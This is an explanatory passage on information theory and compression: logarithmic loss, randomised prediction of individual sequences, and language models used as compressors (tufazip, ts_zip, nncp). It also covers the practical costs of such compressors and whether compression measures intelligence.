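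Vovk recommends logarithmic loss for comparing algorithms because it is the most selective. But his result concerns total losses, and the difference matters much less for average losses. After a million rounds, the forecaster in the table has lost an average of only 0.0006 nats per round.

The difference between the losses also disappears if all forecasts stay between $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$ for some fixed $\varepsilon$ above zero. The same algorithms are then optimal under all the smooth losses Vovk considers. He notes that machine learning researchers often truncate forecasts this way. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the excess under logarithmic loss is at most about 50 times the excess under squared loss, plus a constant. On the run of zeros, a forecaster who truncates is not optimal under either loss, since she loses at least 0.0001 per round in squared loss and 0.01 nats in logarithmic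 loss.

Cabrera Pacheco and Williamson give a geometric version of Vovk's result. A loss is as selective as logarithmic loss if the set of loss pairs for logarithmic loss can slide around inside a scaled copy of the other loss's set. The condition for mixability swaps the two sets.

### Accuracy

Logarithmic loss and accuracy can rank two forecasters in opposite orders. For example, one forecaster might always give the right answer probability 0.51, while another gives her preferred answer probability 0.99 but is wrong 5% of the time. The second forecaster has lower logarithmic loss even though she is less accurate.

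| Forecaster | Errors | Loss per round | Loss per round after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.51 on the right answer | 0% | 0.97 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.99, with 5% wrong | 5% | 0.35 bits | 0.29 bits |

The first forecaster is perfect if only the answers count. But a bettor at even odds would rather follow the second, whose forecasts multiply the bettor's money by about 1.57 per round, compared with 1.02 for the first. The last column shows the losses if someone who knows both track records replaces 0.51 with 1 and 0.99 with 0.95. The first forecaster then has the lower loss. Her original forecasts contained all the information needed to predict perfectly, but they greatly understated her reliability.

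Lower logarithmic loss therefore does not guarantee fewer errors. The error rate can't exceed the average loss in bits, by the argument about wrong guesses, but for the second forecaster that limit is 35%, seven times her actual error rate.

### Arbitrary sequences need randomisation

The transfer bound assumes that a probabilistic source generates the data, and it fails for error counting on arbitrary sequences. Suppose the sequence is 010101… and the comparison class contains all fixed forecasts. After 10,000 symbols, the Krichevsky-Trofimov rule has a regret of only 7 bits. But a decision-maker who always guesses the symbol to which the rule assigns the higher probability does badly. After each 0, she has seen one more 0 than 1, so she guesses 0 and is wrong. After each 1, the counts are tied, so she guesses at random and is wrong half the time. She errs on about 75% of the symbols, while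 always guessing 0 would be wrong on 50%, so her regret is about 2,500 errors.

An opponent can do even more damage to a predictor that never randomises, by working out each guess in advance and producing the other symbol. The predictor is then always wrong, although always guessing the more common of the two symbols would be right at least half the time on the same sequence.

Feder, Merhav and Gutman (1992), in *Universal Prediction of Individual Sequences*, randomise only when the counts are nearly equal. Let $\hat p$ be the Laplace forecast for the symbol with the higher count after $t$ symbols, and let $\varepsilon_t=1/(2\sqrt{t+2})$. If $\hat p$ is above $\tfrac12+\varepsilon_t$, the predictor guesses that symbol. Otherwise, it guesses that symbol with probability

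$$\frac12+\frac{\hat p-\frac12}{2\varepsilon_t},$$

which rises steadily from 1/2 to 1 as the lead grows. The expected number of errors exceeds that of the better constant guess by at most $\sqrt{n+1}+\tfrac12$ on every sequence. This is about 100 errors in 10,000 symbols, and no method can improve on the $\sqrt n$ rate. On 010101…, the regret falls from 2,500 errors to about 50. The opponent may know the rule and the past, but he must choose each symbol without seeing the predictor's random choice.

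Feder and colleagues then use all finite-state predictors as the benchmark. They define the finite-state predictability of a sequence as the lowest long-run fraction of errors that such predictors can achieve. This fraction is 0 for a perfectly predictable sequence and 1/2 for a totally unpredictable one.

As under logarithmic loss, Markov predictors have the same limit. On any finite sequence, the error rate of the best order-$k$ Markov predictor exceeds that of any predictor with $S$ states by at most

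$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln S}{2(k+1)}}.$$

The proof bounds the difference in entropy between the two predictors, then converts it into a difference in errors. This conversion introduces the square root. For 1,024 states and $k=99$, the bound is 0.19.

A predictor that uses the Lempel-Ziv tree, whose contexts grow as the data arrive, can match this limit without fixing $k$. At each node it keeps counts of the symbols that followed and applies the randomised rule to them, with a margin that depends on how often it has visited that node. Feder and colleagues proved that this predictor achieves the finite-state predictability of every binary sequence. Other researchers independently proposed the same predictor for loading pages into a computer's cache before a program requests them.

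Convergence is very slow. The tree has up to about $n/\log_2 n$ nodes, and each adds errors proportional to the square root of its visits, so the extra error rate is of order $1/\sqrt{\log_2 n}$. Ignoring the constant factor, this is 0.22 after a million symbols and 0.16 after a trillion.

Feder and colleagues also asked how far compressibility determines predictability. If the best finite-state loss is $\rho$ bits per symbol, the best finite-state error rate $\pi$ satisfies

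$$h^{-1}(\rho)\;\le\;\pi\;\le\;\frac\rho2,$$

where $h^{-1}(\rho)$ is the bias below 1/2 of a coin with entropy $\rho$. For $\rho=0.469$, the error rate can be anywhere from 10% to 23.4%. Tosses of a 0.9 coin reach the lower limit. A sequence reaches the upper limit if 46.9% of its symbols are fair tosses at positions that a finite-state predictor can identify, and the rest are perfectly predictable. The two limits meet only at 0 and 1 bit, so a sequence is perfectly predictable exactly when its loss can be zero and totally unpredictable exactly when no finite-state code can compress it.

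A forecaster who does not know how her readers will use her forecasts needs a guarantee that covers all their losses. *U-Calibration* (2023) shows that on arbitrary binary sequences, optimising for a single loss cannot guarantee low regret for every reader. Forecasts are calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Calibrated forecasts give every reader a regret per round that goes to zero, but more slowly than forecasts aimed at one loss. The paper instead minimises the largest regret over all bounded proper losses, and its algorithm keeps this within order $\sqrt n$. If readers respond to each forecast in a fixed way, the forecaster must randomise her forecasts, since an opponent could otherwise predict every reader's action.

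## What does the link to compression say about language models?

A language model is a probability assignment for text. It treats text as a sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or single characters) and gives a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining, the first stage of its training, adjusts the model's weights to lower its average logarithmic loss on a very large collection of text. Machine learning researchers call this average the cross-entropy loss. The model's total loss on a text, measured in bits, is within two bits of the length to which the model and an arithmetic coder would compress that text. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, concludes that pretraining directly optimises a model's ability to encode data in as few bits as possible.

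A good compressor produces bits that look random, since any remaining pattern would allow further compression. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* (2024) reports that a Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, predicted no better than chance when trained on text that another model had compressed by arithmetic coding. The bits still contained the whole text, but recovering it required the model that had compressed it.

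### Bits per byte

Developers usually report loss in nats per token. To get bits per byte, we convert nats to bits and divide by the average number of bytes in a token:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{nats per token}}{\ln 2}\times\frac{\text{number of tokens}}{\text{number of bytes}}.$$

The second factor depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models read the same 9,000 bytes of English, one using a large vocabulary with long tokens and the other a small vocabulary with short ones.

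| | Model with long tokens | Model with short tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the text | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Loss per token | 2.0 nats | 1.5 nats |
| Total loss | 5,771 bits | 6,492 bits |
| Bits per byte | 0.641 | 0.721 |
| Compressed size | 722 bytes | 812 bytes |

The second model has the lower loss per token but compresses the text less. Its tokens are shorter, so it makes more predictions, and each is easier because it covers less text. Loss per token is therefore comparable only between models that share a tokenizer. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token in nats, has the same limitation.

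Even bits per byte can be compared only on the same text. Russian text takes about two bytes per letter in the usual encoding, which lowers its bits per byte regardless of the model.

The summed loss also slightly overstates how improbable the text is under the model. The word "cat" might be one token or three, and the model gives some probability to each version. A compressor uses only one version, so it wastes the probability of the others. *tufazip* (He, 2026) therefore states that loss equals code length for a fixed tokenization.

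### Should the model's size count?

Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, drew wide attention to the equivalence by using large pretrained models as compressors. Their largest, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and was trained mainly on text. It compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, while PNG, a standard image format, reached 58.5%. It compressed recordings of speech to 16.4%, while the audio format FLAC reached 30.3%. Chinchilla's weights did not change during the test, so it could adapt to each image or recording only by using the bytes it had already processed.

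They also compressed enwik9, the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia, in separate pieces of 2,048 bytes. *Training LLMs over Neurally Compressed Text* gives their result as about 12-fold compression, or 8.3% of the original size (0.67 bits per byte).

None of these rates includes the model, which the decoder also needs. At two bytes per weight, Chinchilla takes up 140 billion bytes, so the compressed Wikipedia text and the model together are about 140 times as large as the original file. If the same rates held on more text, it would take nearly 600 gigabytes of text before the model and compressed text together were smaller than the output of the common program gzip.

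Leaving the model's size out of the total makes sense if sender and receiver already have the model and use it for many files. A contest on one known file has to count it, because otherwise a decoder could contain the file itself and need no compressed data. Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* therefore ranks programs by the compressed size of enwik9 plus the size of the zipped decompressor, including everything it needs.

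### Learning while compressing

A compressor can avoid sending its trained weights by training during compression. The encoder and decoder start from the same weights. The encoder predicts the next stretch of text, uses the prediction to encode it, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on that stretch. The decoder makes the same prediction, recovers the text, and adjusts its weights in the same way. Laplace's rule for coin tosses works the same way, but updates two counts instead of millions of weights.

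With this method, the model's early forecasts are poor and use many bits, so the final file is small only if the model learns both quickly and well. Decoding also takes about as long as encoding, since the decoder has to repeat the training. For enwik9, Mahoney's table lists 2.8 days each for encoding and decoding with nncp, a Transformer that learns this way.

The same calculation applies to pretraining, if the model sees each text once and its loss is measured before it learns from that text. The sum of the losses is then a code length for the whole training collection. A receiver needs only the compressed data and the training program. The weights don't have to be sent, because the receiver would reproduce them by repeating the training as it decodes the text. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. If its loss had averaged 2 nats per token over training and a token had averaged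 4.5 bytes, its 6.3 terabytes of text would have compressed to about 505 gigabytes.

### tufazip

He released tufazip in October 2026. It combines the two approaches by sending a small trained model and letting a larger one learn from the file. It compresses enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per byte, including the weights and the decoder.

He first trained a Transformer with 34 million weights and stored it in 4.33 million bytes, about one bit per weight. The compressor copies two of the trained layers from this model into the twelve layers of a larger Transformer with 163 million weights, then updates each of the twelve separately as it reads the file. The 4.33 million bytes add 0.035 bits per byte to the result, so starting from trained weights is worthwhile only if it lowers the average loss by more than that.

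By contrast, Fabrice Bellard's program *ts_zip* uses a similar-sized pretrained language model whose 169 million weights stay fixed, so it does not learn from the file.

| Compressor | enwik9 without the model's weights | enwik9 with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, in separate pieces | 83 MB | about 140,000 MB |
| ts_zip | 135 MB | about 304 MB, at one byte per weight |
| tufazip | 101 MB | 105 MB |
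| gzip | 323 MB | 323 MB |

ts_zip is much faster. It processes up to a megabyte per second on a consumer graphics card, so enwik9 could take as little as 17 minutes. Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB*, reports that tufazip needs two Nvidia B200 processors, which are built for data centres, and about a week to compress or decompress the file.

Rissanen's formula for the extra code length due to unknown parameters does not give a useful estimate at this scale. For 163 million weights and a billion symbols, $(k/2)\log_2 n$ is about 300 megabytes, nearly three times the size of tufazip's whole compressed file. The formula applies to sequences that are very long compared with the number of parameters, and here the text has only about six bytes per weight.

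Downing and He disagree about tufazip's rank. He says it was second on Mahoney's benchmark when he submitted it on September 7, 2026, while Downing's article says that a dozen hybrid compressors, which do not rely on a neural network alone, can beat its score. The benchmark's table of March 25, 2026 contradicts the article. The smallest total in the table is 107,261,318 bytes, for nncp, and the best hybrid, cmix, has 108,244,767. tufazip's total is smaller than those of all 215 programs listed. It could still have been second in September if one better program had arrived since March. But if it was second then, at least eleven more better programs would have had to appear in the next eleven weeks for a dozen to be ahead by late November.

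### Encoder and decoder must compute the same numbers

Arithmetic coding fails if the decoder's probabilities differ from the encoder's, and neural networks make exact agreement difficult. Computers round the result of every addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from left to right gives 0.6000000000000001, but adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and how they split a sum can depend on the chip, the software version or the number of texts they process together.

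People chatting with a model rarely notice such differences, but a single one can corrupt the rest of a compressed file. Rounding the probabilities more coarsely does not remove the problem. If the two machines' values differ by one ten-millionth and are rounded to multiples of 1/65,536, they will still round to different multiples about once in 150 times, and a book has more than 100,000 tokens. Online learning makes the problem worse because each mismatch also changes the weights.

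The simplest remedy is to compress and decompress on identical equipment. The documentation of *nncp v2.1* guarantees matching models only on exactly the same hardware and software versions. According to *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026), both sides must also use the same model, tokenizer, list of allowed tokens, rule for cutting off old context, and coder settings. ts_zip instead fixes the order of its calculations so that different machines get the same results. Its files are still a poor choice for an archive, since Bellard warns users not to expect one version to read another's files.

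### A model call for every token

Gzip looks up earlier copies of a string, but a language model runs a large calculation for each token. Kipf, Schmidt and colleagues complain that recent papers on compression with language models left out running times, and ask when the method would become economically viable. Adams and colleagues cite their work for the conclusion that the method is not economical with standard, unmodified software.

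Adams and colleagues then looked for what slowed compression down. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on one Nvidia A100 processor, and split 100 megabytes of Wikipedia text into 256 streams that the model handled in parallel. The first version, which used Hugging Face's Transformers library, compressed 1.8 kilobytes per second. The program spent 97% of its time on arithmetic coding rather than on running the model, because at every step it processed a probability for each token in the vocabulary.

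The encoder already has the next token, so it needs only the two ends of that token's interval. When the graphics processor calculated these two numbers and passed on only those, speed rose to 34.7 kilobytes per second and the compression ratio stayed at about 7. Caching the intermediate results for earlier tokens is just as important. Without the cache, speed fell from 34.4 to 3.0 kilobytes per second.

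Programs designed to serve many users at once were slower than the plain library, with vLLM running at 13.0 kilobytes per second and TensorRT-LLM at 8.1. They are built to schedule independent requests, while compression requires forecasts in a fixed order. In a separate test, giving vLLM eight known tokens at a time, so that one request returned eight forecasts, raised its speed from 3.1 to 11.6 kilobytes per second.

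Adams and colleagues recorded a top speed of 181 kilobytes per second, at a compression ratio of 7.17. At that speed, a gigabyte would take about an hour and a half. In Mahoney's table, gzip takes 101 seconds to compress enwik9, a one-gigabyte file, and 17 seconds to decompress it.

Some of these remedies help only the encoder. A decoder does not yet have the next token, so it can't get eight forecasts at once, and it has to search the intervals of all possible tokens for the one that contains the encoded number. Splitting the text into streams helps both the encoder and the decoder, but then no stream can use another's text as context.

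Adams and colleagues also built a version that stores ranks instead of using probabilities. If the actual token was the model's third choice, the file stores a rank of 2, because two tokens had higher scores. The method resembles Shannon's guessing experiment. Storing ranks needs less calculation, but it discards part of the forecast. A first choice with probability 0.51 and one with probability 0.99 both get rank zero, although their ideal code lengths are 0.97 and 0.0145 bits.

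### Does compression measure intelligence?

*Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2006) argues that ideal text compression would amount to passing the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by their written answers. An ideal compressor of human conversation would have the correct probability for every text and therefore, by the chain rule, for each answer to a question. A machine that picked its answers at random with these probabilities would answer exactly as people do, so no judge could do better than guessing. The Hutter Prize, which rewards lossless compression of Wikipedia, has the same motivation. Solomonoff's mixture is the theoretical limit of this idea, but no program can compute it.

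The argument is sound for an ideal compressor, but it tells us little about one that is merely very good. A model can have a low average loss and still fail completely at something rare. Suppose a text contains one arithmetic answer in every 100,000 bytes, and a model loses 10 extra bits on each because it can't do arithmetic. This raises its average loss by only 0.0001 bits per byte. The gap between tufazip and nncp on enwik9 is 150 times as large, and it could come entirely from better predictions of spelling and page layout.

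Whether compression tracks ability in real models is therefore an empirical question. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang and colleagues (2024) compared about thirty public language models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematical reasoning. For each area, they measured how well the models compressed related text, such as code for programming. Models that needed fewer bits per character had higher average benchmark scores. The correlation was about −0.95 in each area, so a straight line accounts for about 90% of the variation in scores.

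This is good evidence that compression can rank pretrained models. Chance also affects compression results less than benchmark scores, because a text of a million tokens gives a million graded forecasts, while a benchmark with 500 questions gives only 500 right or wrong answers. But the correlation does not show that compression and intelligence are the same. Larger models with more training data do better at both, and a new kind of model might not follow the same trend.

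*Information Capacity* (2025) starts from the same correlation but measures efficiency. It relates the bits a model saves to the computation it needs, and it accounts for the tokenizer, since longer tokens mean fewer model calls. Models of different sizes from one series had similar scores, so a developer could use a small model's score to predict how well a larger one would do. A high score means that a model compresses well for the computation it uses, so a small model can score highly without being especially capable.

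One objection to using compression to measure ability is that the result depends on the text. With a model of about the same size, tufazip compresses enwik9 better than ts_zip does, largely because it adapts to that one file. The file also contains a lot of page markup, which has little to do with reasoning. Bellard notes that ts_zip achieves little compression on binary files, such as programs in machine code, because its model was trained mostly on English text. Some newer tests use other material. In *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, Haddadi and Teahan (2026) tested language models on non-English and unstructured text. *The 2026 Algorithmic Information Theory Data Compression Challenge* (2026) compares general-purpose compressors and allows at most 8 gigabytes of memory, far too little for a model like Chinchilla.

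Memorised text is a more serious problem for pretrained models, most of which were trained on Wikipedia. If a model has memorised a tenth of a test text, its loss on that part is almost zero, and a score of 0.70 bits per byte would fall to about 0.63 with no improvement on new text. Huang and colleagues reduced this risk by collecting recent text. A benchmark that counts the decoder's size avoids the problem, because anything memorised beforehand adds to that size.

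The link to compression is weakest for the models that people use most. After pretraining, developers train a model further to follow instructions and solve problems, and this later training does not minimise the loss on ordinary text. Suppose people who discuss some yes-or-no question online give the right answer 70% of the time. A pretrained model that matches them assigns probability 0.7 to the right answer and has an expected loss of 0.88 bits. After further training, the model might assign probability 0.98 to the right answer. This makes it far more useful to someone who wants the answer, but raises its expected loss on what people write to 1.71 bits.

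Many recent models also write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Their loss on a text measures only how well they predict it without that reasoning, so two models with equal bits per byte may differ widely in the problems they can solve.
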